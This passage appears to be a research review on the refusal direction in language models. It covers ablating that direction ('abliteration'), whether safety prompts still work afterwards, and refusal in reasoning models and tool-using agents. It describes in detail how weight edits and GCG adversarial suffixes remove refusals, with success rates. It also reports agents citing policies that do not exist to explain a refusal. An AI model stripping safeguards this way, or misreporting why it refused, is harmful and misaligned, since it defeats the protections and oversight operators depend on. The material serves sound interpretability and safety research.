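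Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote harmless prompts on the same subjects. He also took 400 everyday prompts from a public collection as a second baseline. From the contrast between the harmful prompts and each baseline, he extracted several directions per layer, removed them from the model's weights one layer at a time, and counted refusals of ten harmful prompts. With the everyday prompts as the baseline, the edited model refused none of the ten at six of the layers, but with the matched prompts it always refused at least nine.

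Petrov argues that removing the difference between the averages barely changed the model because matching had made that difference about ten times smaller. This is doubtful for directional ablation as Arditi and colleagues define it. Their formula uses r̂, the difference rescaled to length 1, so the original length has no effect. If Petrov's software did not rescale the vectors, his edit may have been too weak to test the matched directions properly. If it did, the result must have another cause. For example, smaller differences are more vulnerable to noise, and harmless questions about hacking may partly activate the refusal signal, so subtracting their average would cancel some of it.

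The result comes from ten test prompts in one small model with an unusual architecture, so it doesn't show that matching always fails. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* used even more closely matched questions, and adding the resulting directions generally increased refusals. But adding a direction is a different test from removing it. Petrov's finding makes it more plausible that the usual r̂ encodes a good deal of information about subject matter.

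Joad and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the directions mainly track why a model refuses, not what the prompt is about. They rewrote prompts to keep the subject but call for a different kind of refusal, such as one based on the model's abilities instead of safety. They then rebuilt the directions from the rewritten prompts and looked at the reasons in the steered models' responses. The method worked less well when a rewritten prompt was still plainly harmful, because the model kept refusing for safety reasons.

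A direction based on harmful requests may therefore fit a warning against dangerous content better than it fits the shop's rule about competitors' prices. *ALTSTEER* compares harmful prompts that were refused with harmful prompts that were answered. The shop's equivalent would compare questions that its rule covers with questions that it doesn't, keeping the rule in the prompt for both. The effect of having a system prompt would then cancel out, and the remaining difference would come mainly from whether the rule applies, along with any difference in subject. Replacing the rule with the one about delivery times would help separate the effect of the rule applying from the effect of the subject.

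### How often a direction passes the tests

Arditi and colleagues found a usable direction in all 13 of their models, but this isn't guaranteed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* applied nearly the same conditions to twelve 1-billion-parameter models, from three pretraining runs on the same data with safety training repeated four times for each. It calculated candidate directions at 16 layers and seven token positions, and in five of the twelve models none met the conditions. To compare models fairly, it also used the same layer and token position for all of them, choosing the combination that passed most often. That combination passed in 5 of the 12 models, and in only 14 of another 72 trained on different data.

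Other models also have few candidate directions. *From Latents to Wires* (2026), which uses directional ablation as a baseline for a different editing method, reports five eligible directions in a Qwen model and three in a GLM model.

A candidate direction that fails the test can still control refusal. For the five models without a passing candidate, the researchers dropped the limit on side effects and chose the direction whose ablation reduced refusal most. Across all twelve models, ablating each model's own direction raised the share of plainly harmful requests it did not refuse from 22–30% to 80–98%. But a direction with side effects on harmless requests probably does more than control refusal, so a safety prompt could move activations along it for reasons unrelated to refusing.

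The best layer for ablation may also be the wrong layer for measuring how far a prompt pushes activations along the refusal direction. The same researchers took pairs of models from different pretraining runs and checked whether the model with the larger projection on a jailbreak prompt also refused it more often. The correlation was 0.31 at layer 11, the fixed layer, and 0.58 at the last token of layer 13, which is just inside the part of the network that Arditi and colleagues' third condition excludes.

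The researchers confirmed the difference by setting one model's projection on each prompt to match another's and comparing the two models' patterns of refusal before and after. At layer 13, this closed 48% of the gap between their agreement and that of two models from the same pretraining run, compared with 3% at layer 11. The correlation at layer 13 fell only to 0.53 after the researchers controlled for how much the model leaned toward refusal words at that point, so the projection reflected more than the words the model was about to write.

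The top layer, which Zheng and colleagues used, may therefore have been a better place to see whether a prompt will cause a refusal than the layer where Arditi and colleagues' vector originates. But a push that appears near the top could still depend on r̂ in lower layers, and Arditi and colleagues ablate r̂ at every layer. Finding that only a small part of the push aligns with r̂ at one layer would not rule out that dependence.

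## What safety prompts still do after the refusal direction is ablated

Arditi and colleagues tested whether a safety prompt still protects a model after r̂ is removed. They edited r̂ out of the weights of several Llama-2 and Qwen chat models, so that no component could write along r̂ and the projection onto it stayed at zero whatever the system prompt contained. They then gave the models 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with and without Llama-2's official safety prompt, and used an automatic classifier to judge which answers were harmful.

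| Edited model | Attack success without the Llama-2 prompt | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 75.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 78.0% |

After ablation, the safety prompt still cut harmful answers from 127 to 36 in Llama-2 7B and from 100 to 7 in the 70B model. The same prompt had little effect on the Qwen models, where harmful answers fell from 126 to 120 in the 7B model and from 134 to 124 in the 14B model. Those drops could easily be chance.

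The difference also appeared when Arditi and colleagues tried 12 system prompts on the two 7B models. Attack success averaged 30.0% in Llama-2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% in Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9. The wording clearly mattered in Llama-2, where the spread is as large as if six prompts had scored about 7% and the other six about 53%. It mattered little in Qwen. With a standard deviation of 5.9, none of the 12 values can be more than about 20 points from the mean, so even the most effective prompt left Qwen giving harmful answers to at least 57% of the requests.

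The Llama-2 result is hard to reconcile with the simplest one-pathway view, in which a safety prompt matters only because it raises the projection on r̂. One pathway could still explain the result if the prompt lowered the threshold for refusal. With r̂ removed, every request has a projection of zero, so a threshold below zero would make the model refuse again. But the model would then refuse harmless requests too, because their projection would be the same as that of harmful ones. Counting the harmless requests that the edited model refuses under the safety prompt would show whether this happens.

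### A second pathway in Llama-2

On the separate-pathway view, the edited Llama-2 models followed the safety prompt as an instruction. Meta trained Llama-2 to keep obeying a system message over many turns of conversation, which may have made it unusually responsive to system prompts. The results across model sizes also fit this view, since larger models generally follow instructions better and the prompt eliminated 72% of harmful answers in the 7B model, 89% in the 13B model and 93% in the 70B model. However, three models are too few to establish a trend.

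Some independent evidence suggests that Llama-2's refusals with and without a safety prompt can weaken separately. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on grade-school maths problems, a kind of harmless training that can erode a model's refusals. They varied whether the official safety prompt was present during the maths training and during a test of 400 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests whose answers received the highest possible harmfulness score.

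| Maths training | Tested without the safety prompt | Tested with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Without the safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| With the safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

The model was least safe when it was tested in the same format it was trained in. When it was trained on maths without the safety prompt, adding the prompt at test time restored nearly all of the lost protection, but when it was trained with the prompt, it was less safe with it than without it. Lyu and colleagues also tested the model trained without the prompt on a differently worded template with no safety instructions. Attack success rose to 20.50%, so a change of format alone can't explain the restored protection.

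This makes it more plausible that something in Llama-2 supports refusal specifically when the safety prompt is present. It doesn't show that prompted and trained refusals depend on different signals, because further training changes many weights at once and could have altered how strongly the safety prompt affects a single refusal signal.

For part of Llama-2's safety training, Meta generated answers with a safety prompt in place and then trained the model to give those answers without the prompt. Llama-2's trained refusals may therefore be partly copies of prompted ones, in which case the two should share much of the same mechanism. This makes it more surprising that the prompt still has an effect after the refusal direction is ablated, and it is a reason to take other explanations for that effect seriously.

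A model can learn a refusal mechanism that keeps working after another is removed. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that disables every refusal mechanism found so far and then rewards the model for still refusing harmful requests, so that it has to develop a new one. Meta did not train Llama-2 this way, so any second mechanism in it would have to be a by-product of ordinary training with system messages.

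### Refusals that depend on a direction the ablation left in place

The ablation may have been incomplete. Arditi and colleagues estimated r̂ from requests without a safety prompt, and refusals made under a safety prompt might depend on a somewhat different direction.

Suppose that, without a safety prompt, the average activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by (5, 0, 0). The refusal direction r̂ is then (1, 0, 0). If the safety prompt changes the difference to (5, 0, 5), ablating r̂ leaves (0, 0, 5), which may be enough for a refusal. A direction estimated with the safety prompt would be (0.71, 0, 0.71), and ablating it would remove the whole difference.

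Ablation is sometimes incomplete. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) estimated refusal directions in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and counted any answer with a low harmfulness score as a refusal. In a version of Llama 8B trained to reason, 38.7% of answers counted as refusals before ablation. Removing a direction estimated at the end of the prompt lowered this to 10.1%, while removing one estimated from the written reasoning instead lowered it to 0.4%. A researcher who tried only the first direction might have mistaken the remaining refusals for evidence of a second pathway.

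Training can also produce refusals that one ablation doesn't remove. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compares models that were pretrained with different approaches to safety. After abliteration, some variants lost many of their refusals, but those trained on a combination of several kinds of safety data still refused most harmful requests without a safety prompt. A refusal that survives in Llama-2 could likewise be a trained refusal that the ablation missed and the safety prompt brought back over the threshold.

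The safety prompt may still work after ablation because the edit leaves part of the trained refusal mechanism intact. Without the prompt, the edited 13B and 70B models still gave no harmful answer to nearly 40% of requests, and some of those responses were probably refusals. These are also the two models where the safety prompt worked best after the edit. This explanation is weaker for the 7B model, which gave no harmful answer to only about 20% of requests after the same edit.

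If directions estimated without a safety prompt generally miss the component that such a prompt uses, the prompt should have protected Qwen too, unless Qwen's r̂ happened to capture more of that component. Siu and colleagues' work with a prompt that made the model refuse everything also hints at some overlap.

Later studies have mostly estimated the refusal direction without the safety prompt. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, for example, used 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests under a neutral system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." To test the explanation, researchers would need to estimate the direction again with the safety prompt present and compare the effects of ablating each one. If ablating the new direction stopped both trained and prompted refusals, the original estimate would have been too narrow and the one-pathway view could still be correct. If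 it stopped only the prompted refusals, the two kinds of refusal would depend on different directions.

### Safer answers without a refusal

The drop in attack success may not come from refusals. Llama-2's official prompt forbids harmful content but contains no instruction to refuse. An edited model could follow this prompt by answering a request for a phishing email with tips on recognising one, which would lower attack success without restoring the model's ability to refuse.

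The share of refusals and the share of safe answers can differ widely even in unedited models. *SafeEvo* (2026), a study of how safety training develops inside models, scored the same answers for explicit refusals and for harmful content. Mistral refused 36% of harmful requests and gave harmful answers to 42%, so at least 22% of its answers were neither. For Llama-3 8B, the figures were 55% and 48%, which add up to more than 100%, so some answers must have opened like refusals and still counted as harmful.

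An intervention can reduce a model's refusal wording much more than its tendency to withhold information. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) asked Gemma 2 9B questions about itself that it normally refuses or evades, such as "What is your system prompt?", and suppressed 250 sparse-autoencoder features associated with those questions. The share of answers with typical refusal wording dropped from 100% to 35%. But a language model acting as judge still classed 40% of the answers as refusals and another 50% as deflections, and Gemma disclosed hardly any more than before.

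Some answers to dangerous requests changed in a similar way when Khindkar and Povarova suppressed features associated with harmful content late in the network. They went from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings that the request was dangerous or that sarin is highly toxic. A count of stock refusal phrases could miss such an answer, and a harmfulness classifier would probably rate it safe. The study used at most 20 questions of each kind and suppressed autoencoder features instead of ablating r̂, so it shows how the two measures can give different results, but not how often they did in Llama-2.

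If the edited Llama-2 models mostly gave safe answers of this kind, that would not contradict Arditi and colleagues' claim about refusal, since the models would still have lost the ability to refuse. But it would count against the one-pathway view of safety prompts, because the prompt would be preventing harm through something the ablation left intact. The result would be closer to the forbidden-word experiments, in which models obeyed a ban on a word by phrasing their answers without it.

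*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* lists clarification and safe help as possible goals of a system prompt, alongside a better balance between harmful compliance and over-refusal. A prompt written to encourage safe help may therefore keep most of its effect when a model can no longer refuse, while one that only orders refusals may lose nearly all of it. Such differences could contribute to the wide spread among the 12 prompts in Llama-2.

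### Whether Qwen follows safety prompts in the first place

After r̂ was removed from Qwen, safety prompts had almost no effect. To count this as support for the one-pathway view, we need evidence that the prompts affected the intact model. If they didn't, removing r̂ can't explain their lack of effect.

Intact Qwen models do respond to at least some safety prompts. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two safety prompts on several models, including the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama-2. One prompt described the model as a safe and harmless assistant that refuses harmful requests "politely but firmly". The other described the model's task as giving safe answers and included an instruction to refuse anything that could cause harm. They disguised HarmBench requests with six kinds of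 jailbreak, such as role-play as a character without ethics, and measured the share of safe answers.

| Intact model | No safety prompt | "Safe assistant" prompt | "Safe task" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 76.8% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 89.7% | 95.8% | 91.7% |

Qwen's unsafe answers fell from 23.2% to 6.6% and 5.1%, and Llama-2's fell from 10.3% to 4.2% and 8.3%. The drop was at least as large for Qwen, so Qwen probably doesn't ignore safety prompts in general.

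Safety prompts help Qwen when the refusal direction r̂ is in place and do little when it is ablated, as the one-pathway view predicts. Llama-2 would then be the exception, with a second route from prompt to safe answer that Qwen lacks. Whether trained refusals and safety prompts share a pathway could depend on how a developer trained the model.

The comparison has weak points, however. Wang and colleagues' prompts explicitly order the model to refuse, while Llama-2's official prompt doesn't. A safety prompt may also help against role-play jailbreaks mainly by giving the model a competing identity, which would not matter for the plain requests that Arditi and colleagues used. Finally, the intact model still has its trained refusals, so a prompt that only reinforces them can look effective.

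The safety prompt's effect on Qwen may also be fragile. On AdvBench requests with the same jailbreaks, the "safe task" prompt raised Qwen's share of safe answers from 79.0% to 96.5%. When Wang and colleagues added three harmless geography questions with answers as examples, the share fell to 75.3%, lower than with no safety prompt. The same addition lowered Llama-2's share from 92.7% to 83.0%. If three harmless examples can cancel the prompt's effect in Qwen, an edit to the weights might also do so without removing any pathway specific to refusal.

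Edits of this kind also affect behavior other than refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared ordinary and abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model on a decision task. The ordinary versions never refused in 10,800 decisions, yet the abliterated versions decided differently, and the edit made Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident. An analysis ruled out poorer instruction-following as the cause, which suggests that abliterated models can still process the instructions in their prompts. But the study used newer Qwen and Gemma models and a different task, so the analysis doesn't show that the older Qwen models retained this ability equally well after their edit.

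### No replication on newer models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the safety-prompt test on newer models with the refusal direction ablated, so the most direct evidence comes from two model families that are several generations old.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested both safety prompts and abliterated models, but their main comparison did not combine the two. They used four open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, along with abliterated versions of them. In that comparison, only intact models that could search Wikipedia or the web received safety prompts.

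Their results also show why a replication would first have to check that the ablation worked. On one test of harmful requests, the abliterated Qwen 2.5 3B refused 6%, compared with 96% for the original. The abliterated Llama 3.2 3B still refused 79%, compared with 98%. Adding a safety prompt to the abliterated Qwen model could show whether the prompt still causes refusals. The same test wouldn't work on the abliterated Llama model, because refusals caused by the prompt couldn't be distinguished from the many trained refusals that remained.

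### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would test one model with r̂ intact and with r̂ ablated, each time with no prompt, with a safety prompt and with a harmless prohibition such as the shop's rule against discussing competitors' prices. It would use three sets of requests:

- plainly harmful requests that the intact model refuses without any prompt
- borderline harmful requests that it answers without a prompt and refuses with the safety prompt
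- questions about competitors' prices that it answers without the rule and declines with it

Each answer would get two scores, one for whether the model refused and one for whether it gave the forbidden content. The forbidden content is harmful material for the safety prompt and a competitor's price for the shop's rule. The shop's rule needs its own check because an ordinary harmfulness classifier would rate every answer about kettles as safe. The three views predict the following.

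| Direction | Prompt | One pathway | Separate pathways | Separate inputs, shared final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | Refuses only plainly harmful requests | Same | Same |
| Intact | Safety prompt | Refuses borderline requests too; few harmful answers | Same | Same |
| Intact | Shop's rule | Declines price questions; gives no prices | Same | Same |
| Ablated | None | Few refusals; many harmful answers | Same | Same |
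| Ablated | Safety prompt | Few refusals; many harmful answers | Refuses nearly as often as when intact; few harmful answers | Some refusals; fewer harmful answers than without the prompt |
| Ablated | Shop's rule | Few refusals; often gives prices | Declines nearly as often as when intact; gives no prices | Some refusals; may leave prices out while answering |

Only the last two rows distinguish between the views, but they mean little without the other four. Arditi and colleagues published a comparison of the ablated model with and without a safety prompt, scored for harmful answers. It did not include a prohibition on something harmless or a separate count of refusals.

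The rows can be combined into one number, the share of the prompt's effect that survives ablation:

S = (R_ablated, prompt − R_ablated, none) / (R_intact, prompt − R_intact, none)

S is the increase in refusal rate that the safety prompt causes in the ablated model, divided by the increase it causes in the intact model on the same requests. Suppose the intact model refuses 5% of borderline requests without the safety prompt and 85% with it, and the ablated model refuses 1% without it and 33% with it. Then S = 32/80 = 0.4. The one-pathway view predicts a value near 0, the separate-pathway view a value near 1, and the intermediate view a value in between. S doesn't work for plainly harmful requests, because the intact model would refuse nearly all of them even without the safety prompt, leaving the denominator close to zero. Llama-2 refuses so readily that researchers might struggle to find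 enough borderline requests for it.

Researchers should also calculate S for forbidden content. If few refusals remained after ablation but the prompt still prevented most harmful answers, the model would be giving safe answers without refusing. If the prompt lost both effects in Qwen but kept both in Llama-2, the difference between the families would be real and would involve refusal itself.

A low S could also come from general damage, so the experiment needs a control in which researchers ablate an unrelated direction. Removing that direction should change the activations about as much as removing r̂ does. A purely random direction would change them too little. In Llama-2 7B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, such a direction accounts on average for only about 0.02% of an activation's squared length.

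*SafeEvo* disabled a set of components that supports refusal and, for comparison, a random set of the same size. Disabling the refusal components ended nearly all refusals in three models. But in Qwen 2.5 7B, disabling the random set also reduced refusals, from 61% to 23%, and raised attack success from 33% to 64%. Disabling the random set in Llama-3 8B reduced refusals from 55% to 38% but barely changed attack success, and doing so in Mistral slightly increased refusals. These figures are rough because each model had only one random set, but they suggest that when a Qwen model loses refusals, the part researchers meant to remove may not account for all of the loss.

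The nearest existing design is from Suresh and colleagues, although they added a direction instead of removing one. They kept the layer and strength fixed across all instructions. Their controls included a random vector of equal length and a direction estimated in the usual way after shuffling the labels for refused and answered questions. They also recorded whether a response combined refusal wording with a real attempt to answer, which would identify cases like the edited Qwen 72B that apologised and then outlined what the user wanted.

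Comparing answers request by request is better than comparing only overall refusal rates, which can hide many individual changes. In one Qwen model, moving a safety instruction from before the question to after it changed the overall refusal rate by less than one percentage point, yet about 15% of the questions switched between an answer and a refusal. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a general instruction to refuse raised the refusal rate by 31 percentage points when it came before the question, but by only 18 when it came after. An ablation test should therefore keep the prompt in the same place throughout.

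As a last control, researchers could put ordinary instructions such as "answer in French" or "use exactly three sentences" in the system prompt and compare how often the intact and ablated models obey. If an ablated Qwen answered in French as reliably as before but ignored the safety prompt, the loss would be specific to prohibitions or refusals. The shop's rule against comparing prices would then help to distinguish between the two, because a model that had lost only its sensitivity to harm should still decline to compare the price of a kettle.

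## Whether the findings hold for reasoning models and tool-using agents

An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse by the time it writes the first words of its reply, so researchers usually read its activations at the end of the prompt. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. If the shop's assistant were a reasoning model, it might first write that the system prompt forbids discussing competitors' prices, that the kettle question is about them, and that it should decline.

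An agent acts by writing tool calls, which are structured commands that other software carries out. With a web search tool, the assistant could look up a competitor's price before writing to the customer. If a rule forbids such searches, it could comply by not making the call, without writing an apology.

### Refusals that depend on the reasoning text

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* studied trained refusals in four open reasoning models. Three of them, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, learned to reason by imitating larger models. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, went through reinforcement learning and explicit safety training. For each request, the researchers had the model write five reasoning texts and then five answers to follow each text. They scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full harmful answer. If the outcome was already settled by the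 end of the prompt, the scores shouldn't depend on which reasoning text an answer followed.

For some requests, the reasoning text completely determined whether the model refused. When asked to teach identity theft, the DeepSeek Llama model always refused after three of its reasoning texts and always complied after the other two. The first sentence often decided the outcome. Answers scored 0.98 on average when the reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", and 0.00 when it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was decided more gradually.

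In the study, fixing the reasoning text also roughly halved the average spread of scores in the two DeepSeek models. This is weaker evidence, because smaller groups of answers can show less spread by chance. If 1 of 25 answers happens to comply, the standard deviation is 0.20 across all 25 but averages 0.08 when they are split into groups of five.

For most requests, the reasoning seems to matter less. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe on the activation at the first token of the reasoning. The probe predicted whether the model's final answer would be a refusal. Its balanced accuracy was 76% to 88% across four models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, where guessing would give 50%. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply at the end of the prompt. For 70% to 97% of requests, the usual outcome was the same with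 reasoning on or off.

The end of the prompt is therefore still a useful place to measure trained refusals, but the activation there may predict a refusal without causing it. It might predict what the model will write, and that text might then produce the refusal.

*First Token Matters* (2026) reports that the late layers of reasoning models favour openings such as "Okay" and suppress "Sorry" at the start of the reasoning, even when the model later refuses. Measuring refusal only by the words a model is about to write would miss these cases.

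### Removing the direction from a reasoning model

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* also compared ablating a direction estimated at the end of the prompt with ablating one estimated from the reasoning text. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity. The researchers tested each ablation on 24 requests that all four models normally refused. The table gives the average scores, where 1 is a full harmful answer.

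| Model | Direction from the end of the prompt | Direction from the reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Ablation was less reliable here than in the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, and neither direction worked best in every model. However, some low scores reflect damage to the model rather than surviving refusals. With the direction from the end of the prompt, about 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs never finished, and the researchers scored those as 0. The finished outputs must have averaged about 0.94. With the direction from the reasoning text, only 4% failed to finish, so the score of 0.52 does mean that a good deal of refusal or hedging survived.

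Ablation also reduced general ability. Scores on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of hard reasoning problems fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. In Llama-3 8B, an ordinary chat model, ablation had lowered the MMLU score by only about 1%.

The researchers conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. That is plausible, but the comparison with chat models is uneven. They measured these losses only for the direction taken from the reasoning text. Reasoning that leads to a refusal probably differs in many ways from reasoning that solves a task, so the direction may include some of what the model needs to solve problems. They also chose layers that gave coherent output and compliance with harmful requests, which is a looser check on side effects than Arditi and colleagues'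 limit on changes to answers to harmless prompts. Finally, one mistake in a long chain of reasoning can spoil the final answer, while MMLU only requires choosing between a few options.

This loss makes it unclear why an ablated model breaks a prompt rule. A model that quotes a competitor's price despite a rule against it may have lost the ability to refuse, or it may no longer reason well enough to recognize that the rule applies. Asking the model which of ten customer questions the rule covers would help distinguish these explanations, because that task requires no refusal.

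### When a rule becomes part of the reasoning

In GPT-OSS-20B, trained refusals come to resemble prompt rules because safety training taught the model to recall a policy and reason about it. When a user asks how to equip a drug laboratory, the context contains no rule against answering at first, but the model adds one by writing in its reasoning that policy disallows the content and that it must refuse.

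A rule in the prompt can enter the model's reasoning in the same way. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a prompt template that contains a safety policy and an instruction to cite the relevant parts while thinking.

Once the shop's assistant has written "I should decline", it can attend to those words when generating later tokens, as it would to any other instruction. A measurement at the end of the prompt misses this because the words haven't been written yet. Ablation removes r̂ from the activations at those tokens but leaves the words in the context. A reasoning model might therefore still follow a prompt rule after ablation, even if an ordinary chat model would not. No published study appears to have tested this hypothesis with a safety prompt.

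In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, on trained refusals in the DeepSeek Llama model. For 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused, they subtracted a refusal direction from its activations and varied how they treated the reasoning text.

| Reasoning text | Direction subtracted during the answer? | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
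| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten with the direction subtracted | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten with the direction subtracted | No | 48% |

With its original reasoning in place, the model still refused 61 of the 100 requests despite the subtraction. The rewritten reasoning alone made the unmodified model answer 48. The reasoning text therefore affects refusal in addition to any effect the intervention has on activations during the answer, as the hypothesis requires.

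The 94% figure is less encouraging for an operator. In a model with permanently edited weights, the ablation also acts while the model writes its reasoning, and in that condition the reasoning seldom preserved a refusal. A prompt rule would survive through the reasoning only if the ablated model still wrote it there. In the published examples, GPT-OSS-20B stopped citing its policy after ablation and looked for innocent readings of the request instead. An operator's rule might hold up better, because the model can copy it from the prompt instead of recalling it from training.

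These results come from one model. Subtracting a direction can also push activations past zero, which ablation never does. That may be why *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found a much weaker effect in the same model when it ablated a direction from the end of the prompt. Yang and colleagues also did not test which sentences in the reasoning sustained the refusals.

Writing down a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to estimate the probability of refusal at each token. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate for harmful requests stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the formatting tokens just before the answer. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, and disabling some of these heads reduced attack success to below 10%. The study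 looked at trained refusals, but a model might similarly conclude that it should follow the shop's rule and then quote the price anyway.

More reasoning can also make a model worse at applying rules. *GMP* (2026) tested two models with content-moderation rules in their context. On the paper's main task, both models applied the rules less accurately when their thinking mode was on.

### Refusing by not making a call

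*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set for agents. It paired two versions of each task, one asking for an answer in prose and the other telling the model to carry out the task with tools. In the tool version, a model counted as complying if it called a function that the harmful task required. The researchers switched off thinking modes where they could, so the results provide little evidence about agents that reason at length.

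They also ran a smaller experiment in which the system prompt forbade the model to disclose private information about third parties to unauthorised recipients. They tested it with 250 requests to do so. The table gives refusal rates for both experiments.

| Model | Harmful tasks: prose → tools | Privacy rule: prose → tools |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% → 9.6% | 99.6% → 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% → 60.7% | 96.4% → 22.0% |
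| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% → 53.7% | 86.4% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% → 29.5% | 84.0% → 1.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% → 45.4% | 67.6% → 22.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% → 78.0% | 56.4% → 48.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% → 67.3% | 81.6% → 70.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% → 79.4% | 34.0% → 29.6% |

On the harmful tasks, tool use lowered refusal rates by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Showing the models the tools while still asking for prose produced 35% to 88% of that drop.

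The models still represented the harm when using tools, but they seemed to have a higher threshold for refusing. They also represented it somewhat differently. Harm directions estimated from prose and from tool use had cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.71, compared with at least 0.94 for two estimates from the same setting.

Disabling neurons gave some evidence that the harm signal depends on different neurons in the two settings. For each setting, the researchers selected the neurons that contributed more to the signal there than in the other setting. In all seven models except GPT-OSS-20B, which has a different architecture, disabling 800 or more of the neurons selected for a setting weakened the signal there more than disabling those selected for the other setting. Attention heads showed no consistent split between the settings. The researchers didn't test whether the models still refused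 after the neurons were disabled, so the results don't show that the two settings have separate refusal mechanisms.

An ablation test suggests that tool refusals and prose refusals share at least part of a refusal direction. The researchers subtracted varying multiples of the activations' projection onto a refusal direction, where a multiple of 1 is ordinary ablation. Among tasks that a model refused both with tools and in prose, tool refusals failed at a smaller multiple than prose refusals in every model where both eventually failed. If tool use raises the threshold for refusal, the remaining refusals are closer to that threshold, so a smaller change can end them. The researchers treat this result as suggestive because the direction may fit tool refusals better than prose refusals.

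Adversarial suffixes, which don't use any direction, also broke tool refusals more easily than prose refusals. With up to 40 optimisation steps per suffix, the GCG attack broke all of Llama-3.1-70B's tool refusals and none of its prose refusals, although the researchers tested only 8 to 12 tasks per model.

An older experiment shows that ablating the refusal direction also reduces refusals in agents that act over many steps. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) gave models tools such as email, a browser and a cryptocurrency wallet. The unmodified 70B model refused all 28 harmful tasks in chat, but with tools it completed 18 and refused 7. After ablation, it completed 26 and refused or failed the other 2. The researchers did not vary a safety prompt.

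### Safety prompts in agents

The privacy experiment in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* comes closer to studying prompt rules than any other research on the internals of agents. Qwen3-8B refused 86% of the forbidden disclosures when answering in prose and none when told to use a tool. Its activations still separated forbidden requests from permitted ones almost perfectly, but the permitted requests were easy to distinguish because they explicitly excluded private information.

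The rule was present in every condition, so the experiment can't show how many of the prose refusals the rule caused. The models might have declined many of the disclosures because of their training. If any use of the named tool counted as compliance, as in the main experiment, a model that sent the message but left out the private detail would count as complying.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) varied a safety prompt in six models that were current in February 2026, but measured only behaviour. The added text told the models to check that each action was authorised and to explain a refusal instead of calling tools. With it, the share of conversations without a forbidden call rose in every model, from 31% to 73% in GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Safety prompts can therefore have large effects on what agents do, but part of the gain may come from using tools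 less. Even without the added text, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of conversations.

In 219 of about 4,500 conversations with the safety prompt, the model made a forbidden tool call but ended with a written refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, so some models may have fetched the data and then declined to share it. An ablation test on an agent would have to count forbidden calls and written refusals separately, because removing the refusal direction could change one without changing the other.

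The reasons agents give for refusing can also mislead. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) added safety language to the system prompts of four tool-using models, and all four cited nonexistent policies more often. For example, a model that failed to retrieve a medical record might say the cause was a privacy restriction, when nobody had set one. A rule quoted in an agent's reply is therefore weak evidence that the rule caused the refusal.

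## Whether one pathway means one point of failure

An operator who combines trained refusals with a safety prompt wants each to catch what the other misses, which works only if they tend to fail on different requests. Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup pumps and sensors. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines common-cause failures as multiple component failures "from shared root causes". The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, counts them among the significant reasons safety systems are unavailable, since they can defeat the redundancy designers built in.

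### How much a shared fault costs

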